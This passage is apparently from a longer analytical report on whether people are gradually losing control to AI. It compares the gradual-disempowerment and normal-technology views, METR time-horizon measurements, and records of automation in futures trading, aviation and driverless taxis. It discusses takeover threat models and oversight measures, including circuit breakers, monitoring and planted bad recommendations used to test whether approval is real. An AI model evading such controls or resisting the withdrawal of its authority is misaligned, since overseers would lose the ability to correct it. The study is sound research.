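Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, made a much more definite forecast. He wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence after its development, and that this would cause human extinction. He placed 40 percentage points of that chance between 2030 and 2040. If such machines exist by 2030 and people have still not ceded control by the end of 2040, at most 10 of his 50 points will remain. If we treat his starting probability as one half, the updated probability will be at most 0.1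 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. Ten years without a loss of control would therefore lower the probability of this forecast far more than 75 such years have lowered that of a forecast spread over a millennium.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the delay between inventing a technology and using it. Factory owners could buy electricity for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because they first had to redesign their factories around it and retrain their workers. Organisations are even more cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as judging whether someone would commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

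They also describe how organisations learn this caution. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

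They think people will keep control because there are many ways to exercise it. Requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, they argue, because either the person starts approving everything without checking or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. But firms can also audit their systems, monitor them for odd behaviour, give them access only to what they need, make their actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop everything when a limit is passed. As machines do more of the work, people will increasingly be employed to supervise them and specify what they should do, much as many factory workers now monitor automated production lines.

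Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to encourage companies to keep AI systems under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo has done well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. As a counterexample, they cite the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which spread quickly despite complaints about harm, partly because nobody could prove which harms they had caused. The essay doesn't cover military AI, so it gives no reason to worry less about Wiener's missiles.

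Both sides think competition will make it too expensive for a person to approve every decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken the other kinds of control too, because these also cost money, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms and regulators to keep them because accidents cost more than the controls do.

### Why growing delegation hardly counts

Cotra and Narayanan discussed a future in which people are chief executives only on paper and have to let AI make all their decisions, because every other company does the same. When Cotra asked whether he expected such a world, Narayanan said he thought people were "definitely headed for that world" but was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which no company today could sensibly do without.

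Growth in delegation can do little to settle whether people are losing control. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that delegation has a 0.95 probability of growing if people are losing control and a 0.90 probability of growing if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began with a 0.50 probability that people are losing control should move to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51.

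Adding more examples of growth helps less than it seems to. Ten independent observations of this strength would have a combined ratio of about 1.7, enough to move the undecided person to a probability of 0.63. But if ten banks automate the same job in the same year because the same cheap model came out, their decisions amount to closer to one observation than ten.

Much better evidence would come from a case in which an AI system caused serious harm and the people responsible tried to withdraw its authority but failed. Suppose such an attempt has a 0.30 probability of failing if people are losing control, and only 0.03 if they are not. One failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise the undecided person's probability that people are losing control from 0.50 to about 0.91. A successful attempt would have a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72, and would lower that probability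 from 0.50 to about 0.42. Success is weaker evidence because most attempts would succeed even if people were gradually losing control, particularly in the early years.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite some successes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules curbed trading with measures such as circuit breakers. Cruise's licence is another example. These cases slightly support their argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor chose them to illustrate it. A proper test would collect every serious accident of a given type and record what people did after each.

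A fair test would also have to separate being unable to withdraw authority from not wanting to. People still drive after a century of fatal crashes because they think cars are worth the deaths, and few would say that cars have taken control. But a trading firm that would go bankrupt without its system might never try to switch it off, so the scorer needs to know both whether the firm tried and what it expected to lose.

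### Measuring authority as well as activity

Counts of how many people use AI are easy to get, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence that machines are making the decisions. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of the doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Even those doctors made the final decision themselves.

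User counts can also overstate how much people use a system. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that would reveal far more about authority than a count of users. These include the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, and the part they play in writing laws and running security forces. Another is AI's share of national output, measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. Still, a company may let software spend a million pounds a year on stationery without supervision and be able to stop it at any moment.

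A test that measures how much authority a system has must therefore also measure how easily people could take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic means of getting it back. They argue that delegation alone is not enough, because people may still have the right to decide, an alternative that could do the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. At a trading firm, a researcher could ask who may cancel the system's mandate, who would trade in its place, and how long the change would take.

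Formal approval is a poor guide to who really decides. If a manager accepts 99.9 per cent of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the manager may have stopped reading them. A firm could check by planting some recommendations it knows are bad. A manager who rejects most of these still has some control over the decisions, while one who approves them all has left the decisions to the system.

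### What would count against each side

Each side should say beforehand what would count against its view. Otherwise it can explain away any result. Narayanan and Kapoor have done this more than most. Cotra and Narayanan imagined being able to see everything inside the AI companies, and finding that the companies were quickly coming to defer broadly to AI systems, which worked at the level of team leaders, handled procurement and moved large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. This is a good test because it is about authority, and because he answered before anyone had the data.

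Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest critics expect AI to take control through superior ability. These critics, Kokotajlo and his co-writers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years. They said this would produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the machine, in laws, customers and organisations, so a machine cannot remove them by improving its own design. But Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded there that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve this self-improvement.

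Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. This criticism is fair. If both sides expect gradual early effects, the likelihood ratio is close to one, so observing them doesn't favor either side.

The two groups later wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk (2025). In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

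The statement came out of a workshop in July 2025. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. For example, they all thought that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Whether AI can book flights by then would therefore be weak evidence of which group was right about the longer term. Both groups also said that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, technology companies and government decisions.

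Evidence against one of their shared predictions appeared within six months. The Asterisk statement said that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that Google had not released its prompt, code or logs, but wrote that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents could work alone, or nearly alone, for very long periods on certain kinds of task. This counts against the prediction about autonomy but not much against what they had said about control, because agents that write an operating system as a demonstration make no binding decisions for anyone.

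That same month, Kapoor and Narayanan also clarified how far their argument about slow adoption extends. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of AI's effects on jobs but not their relative calm about its dangers. They replied that these were separate arguments. They agreed that slow adoption protects jobs, but said that someone who wants to use AI for an attack does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They rely instead on society becoming better at defending itself against attacks and recovering from them. A record of slow adoption would therefore confirm their view about jobs but not their view about AI's dangers.

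Kulveit and colleagues do not give an equally clear condition for failure. They list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and a scorer would need that distinction. Their argument still suggests a fair condition. They expect rules that limit AI's influence to be expensive, firms to evade them and rival countries to gain from ignoring them. It would count against their argument if a country in which machines did most of the work kept such rules for a decade, remained accountable to its voters and did not fall behind its rivals. If human labour kept its 60 per cent share of output, the argument would remain untested because machines would not yet have replaced people.

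A fair test has to check whether enough people can still judge the machine's work and arrange for someone or something else to do it. A mill manager, for example, needs to recognise bad cloth but doesn't need to be able to weave. A loss of manual skill would not show which side was right, because both expect people to stop doing many tasks by hand.

Wiener also worried that most people would lose control to the few who own the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor count concentrated power among the serious risks of normal technology, so a scorer who finds that somebody can overrule a system must also record who that is. The entries in the table follow from the two sides' arguments, but neither side has published such a list.

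| What to observe | If people are losing control | If people are keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Attempts to take a task back fail, or organisations give up because the cost has become ruinous | Organisations take tasks back after serious failures and carry on at a bearable cost |
| Who can overrule the system | People approve nearly everything, miss planted errors, or act too late to matter | Identifiable people reject bad decisions in time, and the system stops when they tell it to |
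| Who sets the aims | Competition sets them, and managers or voters cannot make a costly change last | Managers, voters and regulators change the aims, and the change lasts even when it reduces profit |
| Whether human skill survives | Employers stop training people, until nobody can judge the work or replace the system | People do less of the work themselves but can still specify it, find errors and arrange a replacement |

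## Controlled tests of what AI can do alone

Turing and Good both expected machines to surpass people in ability before anyone lost control to them. Researchers can test the prediction about ability by giving people and machines the same work and comparing the results. The best-known comparison is the time horizon, the measure behind Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, which METR introduced in March 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people have reposted its chart so often that it is known as "the METR graph". Those who share it often conclude that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

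### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model identifies which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program that tests share trades on past data run 30 times faster. The model works on each task with software tools but without human help, and a program scores the result.

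METR first measured how long the tasks take people. It timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a single slow attempt than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

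Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the task's length, *t*:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Both take the values that best fit the model's passes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

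Suppose a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 attempts a 15-minute task. Then *x* is log 60 − log 15, or about 1.386, and *p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. On a four-hour task, the same model would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

This model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. It is shorter because a model succeeds more often on easier tasks, and the flatter the curve, the easier the tasks must be. In general, the 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If this model's slope were 0.8 instead of 1, its 80 per cent horizon would be under 11 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent ones. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours in a March 2026 analysis by METR (2026) but an 80 per cent horizon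 of little more than one hour.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores whether models fail longer tasks more often simply because they have more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the risk were the same for every minute the task would take a human, a model that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 19 minutes. METR measured larger gaps between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, partly because models occasionally fail very short tasks that should be easy for them.

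According to METR (2026), a model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace half the time. People often mistake this for how long an AI can work by itself, but the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The time horizon also differs from how long users let an agent run before they step in, which depends partly on the users.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. They calculated that, if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

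By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives estimates from the larger set, with the February estimate for Opus 4.6 added.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
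| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Some of this change came from the new tasks rather than the models, because METR's estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

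In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend METR published in March 2025 implied seven to eight hours by then.

The first and last points in the series give a slightly slower rate. The horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours.

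The difference doesn't show that METR made an error, because its fitted trend uses all the models in the data and their release dates, while the simple calculation uses two rounded estimates and the dates when METR published them. Either estimate may lie some way off the trend line, and the two come from different sets of tasks. Uncertainty about the starting point alone could explain the difference. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 32 minutes, the bottom of its range, the simple calculation gives a doubling every 3.5 months. If it was 1 hour 46 minutes, the top of the range, the calculation gives 5.1 months.

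In January, Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, and in March she raised her forecast to more than 100. The November result of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though the year isn't quite over and METR has changed the tasks.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 167 hours around September 2027, well before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave. It is hard to say what that would mean in practice, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take a person a month involve working with other people, and the method doesn't specify how much help the model would get from a manager.

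Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in this easy stretch. The rise since then fell outside it, so it can't explain why progress has been so fast since early 2025.

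### Tasks that need judgement

A program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research idea was worth trying. METR therefore added tasks that people have to score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

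The models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a model could clear that bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgement.

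Good's intelligence explosion depends on judgement of this kind. A machine that designs its successor must choose which ideas to pursue, often long before anyone can tell whether the choice was right. If models became excellent at running experiments but stayed mediocre at choosing them, people would still have to direct the research, and their speed would limit progress.

METR (2026) made a similar distinction after testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR had much more internal information for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding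 up the company's research.

### Objections to the measure

Critics have objected to the choice of tasks, the human completion times and the automatic scoring. METR accepts much of this criticism, but usually replies that the rate at which horizons grow is more reliable than any one model's horizon. If the tasks were unusually easy, every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay about the same.

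That reply is weaker when the set of tasks changes. In January, METR replaced some tasks and added others, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. A few tasks can also change a single estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

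Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what was on it. Even within programming, longer tasks may not be harder. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, was not correlated with whether a model could do it. METR's author said they did not know why.

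The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. When it compared such estimates with actual times, about 80 per cent were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated. METR thinks correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent or none at all.

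Other problems with the human times make the horizons too short. METR ignores people's failed attempts, on the grounds that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent across all the variations in the analysis, which supports METR's reply. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

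A model's measured time horizon also depends heavily on whose working times it is compared with. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the programmers who maintained METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A model with a two-hour horizon measured against contractors might therefore have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes measured against someone who knows the code. A company deciding whether to give work to a model instead of its own experienced staff should use the shorter figure.

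The objection to automatic scoring is harder to answer. AI companies train models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers, so the training covers exactly the kind of task that METR finds easiest to score. METR concedes that to avoid overstating what models can do in real work, it would need more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, and that these are difficult to make. It has noted that other benchmarks show similar growth, but the critic who wrote *Against the METR graph* replied on Transformer that these have the same faults, because many rely on guesses about how long humans take and the companies tune their models for all of them.

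Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence that progress isn't limited to the tidiest tasks, although a program could score even the messiest tasks in the study.

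Models have done less well on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

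Naam is right that there is a gap, but his figures probably exaggerate what it implies about METR. He estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements, so any error in the conversion affects the result. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. If the companies judged a task's length by how long it would take their own staff, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap without any fault in the automatic scoring.

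### Ability without authority

These tests support the claim that machines can come to outperform people, at least in one area. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models' time horizons have grown from two seconds to more than a day of human work in seven years, which makes control by superior ability look like a less distant worry than if they had stayed at a few minutes.

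But control by superior ability also requires machines to defeat people who are trying to overrule them, and METR's tasks rarely involve an opponent. Five tasks in the March 2025 set required a model to write code that could withstand an adversary. No METR task has a manager trying to cancel the model's work while the model tries to carry on. A real contest would be messy and change quickly, and models did worse in those conditions. It would also need a conflict over aims, whereas METR gives the model its aim and measures how well the model achieves it.

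The tests don't measure authority, because nothing a model does in them takes effect outside the test. A model that passes the eight-hour trading task has made a program for simulating trades run faster. It makes no real trades, and METR's staff can delete its work after scoring it. The tests give a model with a 27-hour horizon no more power to commit anybody's money than a model with a two-second horizon.

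A long horizon doesn't show that a firm should delegate the work. Suppose a trading firm has a four-hour job that a model gets right half the time, and a trader redoes it whenever the model fails. If the trader can check the result in half an hour, the job takes 2.5 hours of the trader's time on average, and the firm gains. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average is 4.5 hours, and the trader would be faster working alone. For a job where one undetected mistake could bankrupt the firm, even a 98 per cent success rate might be too low. METR can't say which models are reliable enough for such a job, because measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR has in total.

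## Long-run records from markets, transport and public offices

METR's tests don't cover authority, but fund managers, airlines, a taxi company and a government have all given some authority to automated systems, in some cases for decades. Their records show how much they handed over and what happened when somebody wanted it back. Most of these systems have far less general ability than a modern language model, so they are poor evidence about control by superior ability. They are reasonable evidence about control by dependence, which doesn't require a very capable machine.

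### Trading by algorithm

Futures markets, where buyers and sellers commit to trade at a fixed price on a later date, have unusually good records of automation. Transaction data from CME, a large American exchange operator, show whether a person or a program entered each order. Haynes and Roberts (2019) used these data in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* to calculate how much of the traded volume came from automated systems. Both worked at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets.

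| Type of futures | Automated share, November 2014 to October 2016 | Automated share, November 2016 to October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

The share rose in all six groups, but not in every market. It fell in one Nasdaq-100 index contract while total volume grew from 134 million contracts to 176 million. In crude oil and the main S&P 500 contract, trades between two programs became less common during the last two years of data, and trades involving at least one person became more common. Haynes and Roberts called the decline in program-to-program trades significant and left its cause for future study. These changes suggest that a market can become more manual without a crisis.

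People also kept a larger share of the complicated trades. Programs accounted for 77 per cent of the volume when traders bought or sold the main S&P 500 contract outright, but only 32 per cent when they bought one contract and sold a related one at the same time.

Trading volume is a poor measure of how much of a market automated traders own. They often closed a position within a minute, while people usually held theirs much longer. If a program buys and sells the same contract fifty times in a day, and a pension fund buys one contract and keeps it for a month, the program accounts for nearly all the volume but owns nothing overnight.

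These figures also don't show who decided to trade. If a fund manager decides to sell 10,000 contracts and has a program sell them gradually, all 10,000 count as automated. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reports another CFTC study, which put the automated share of currency futures at 91 per cent, but it goes too far in describing this trading as happening "with nary a human involved".

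### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of automated trading began with a sale of this kind. An American fund manager wanted to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated what happened next and released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

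The sale started at 2:32 pm. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If other programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though there were no new buyers.

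In the 2010 flash crash, a fund's program finished in 20 minutes a sale that could take about five hours, according to the official summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the fund for buyers.

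At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which undid some of the damage.

This is close to the danger Wiener described in 1960, in which a fast machine carries out a badly stated purpose. The fund wanted a good price, but its instructions covered only volume. Yet no person had to notice the problem in time, because people at the exchange had exercised control in advance by programming its computer to pause trading when prices were about to fall too far.

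The SEC extended this approach to shares in June 2010, when it approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Limits that block trades too far from the recent average price later replaced this rule. Other reforms came more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term had no precise legal definition, and that in June 2014 the SEC's chair was still proposing to make all high-frequency firms register with the agency.

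The regulators restricted what algorithms could do in a crisis but did not try to return trading to people. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that some forms of control take less work than approving every action. The trading halts also apply to every firm in the market, so no firm loses business to its rivals by obeying them. But they don't show that the markets could function without algorithms.

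### Autopilots and pilots' skill

Airlines have delegated much of the handling of their aircraft to automated systems, but people still choose where they go. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department, told the Senate that an autopilot guides the aircraft and a modern auto-throttle can control engine power from take-off to touchdown. Its earlier report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), describes how pilots have gone from flying by hand to spending most of their time monitoring the automation.

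The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, estimates that automation is in use for 90 per cent of flight time, according to the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. This single estimate doesn't show how fast the share has grown.

Pilots can disconnect the autopilot whenever they like, but they need to be able to fly without it. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions, and the auditors expected pilots to get fewer chances to practise. They also cited a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots as evidence that pilots tend to overestimate their manual skill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying*. The simulator study that Gawron summarises was more reassuring about hand-flying, but neither study followed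 the same pilots over many years.

In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to reverse a loss of skill by having their pilots practise flying by hand. That July, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of a runway at San Francisco after its crew failed to notice that the auto-throttle was no longer maintaining their speed. According to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*, auditors complained nearly three years after the alert that the FAA had not checked whether pilots were flying by hand more. The FAA agreed to help airlines monitor their pilots but denied that training was inadequate.

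Regulators were much firmer with one piece of software on the Boeing 737 MAX. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The crews had switches to cut power to the motor the software used, but they did not regain control in time. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. The FAA let it fly again after 20 months, once Boeing changed the software so that it could no longer overpower the pilots. Airlines could comply because they had other aircraft, on which they kept using autopilots.

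### Cars without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Sherwood News. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo's own analysis estimates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. This estimate helps to explain why regulators have let the service expand.

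California publishes more detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9 per cent of them without a rider.

People still help the cars remotely. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 staff were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer questions that a car's software sends in unclear situations, but they don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. The software can use or reject their answers, which reverses the usual arrangement in which a machine recommends and a person decides.

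That arrangement does not always catch a person's mistake. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes the incident and criticizes all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff intervened. Hubbard's figures partly fill that gap for Waymo. Remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

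Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, these requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them at around 5 pm, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that its cars in the affected area stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day, though not always because of the lights. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

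The human check had become a bottleneck. Waymo responded partly by alerting its cars' software to blackouts, so that the cars request confirmation less often and make more decisions without it. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues expect, though the check was causing traffic jams, and the company could still take every car off the road.

In May 2026 Waymo withdrew some of its cars' authority. It had already restricted freeway driving in April, after cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator. It also paused all service in Atlanta while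 it worked on how its cars handled flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

According to the recall report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Hubbard dates this to the end of July, perhaps because the earlier trips had no public passengers. Waymo's weekly rides in California were about 9 per cent below their June level in July and August, but reached a record in September.

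State regulators can also stop a driverless service against the company's wishes. On 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. KQED reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information, and says the department can suspend a permit immediately and indefinitely. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it never resumed its driverless service. A California State Assembly paper later described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

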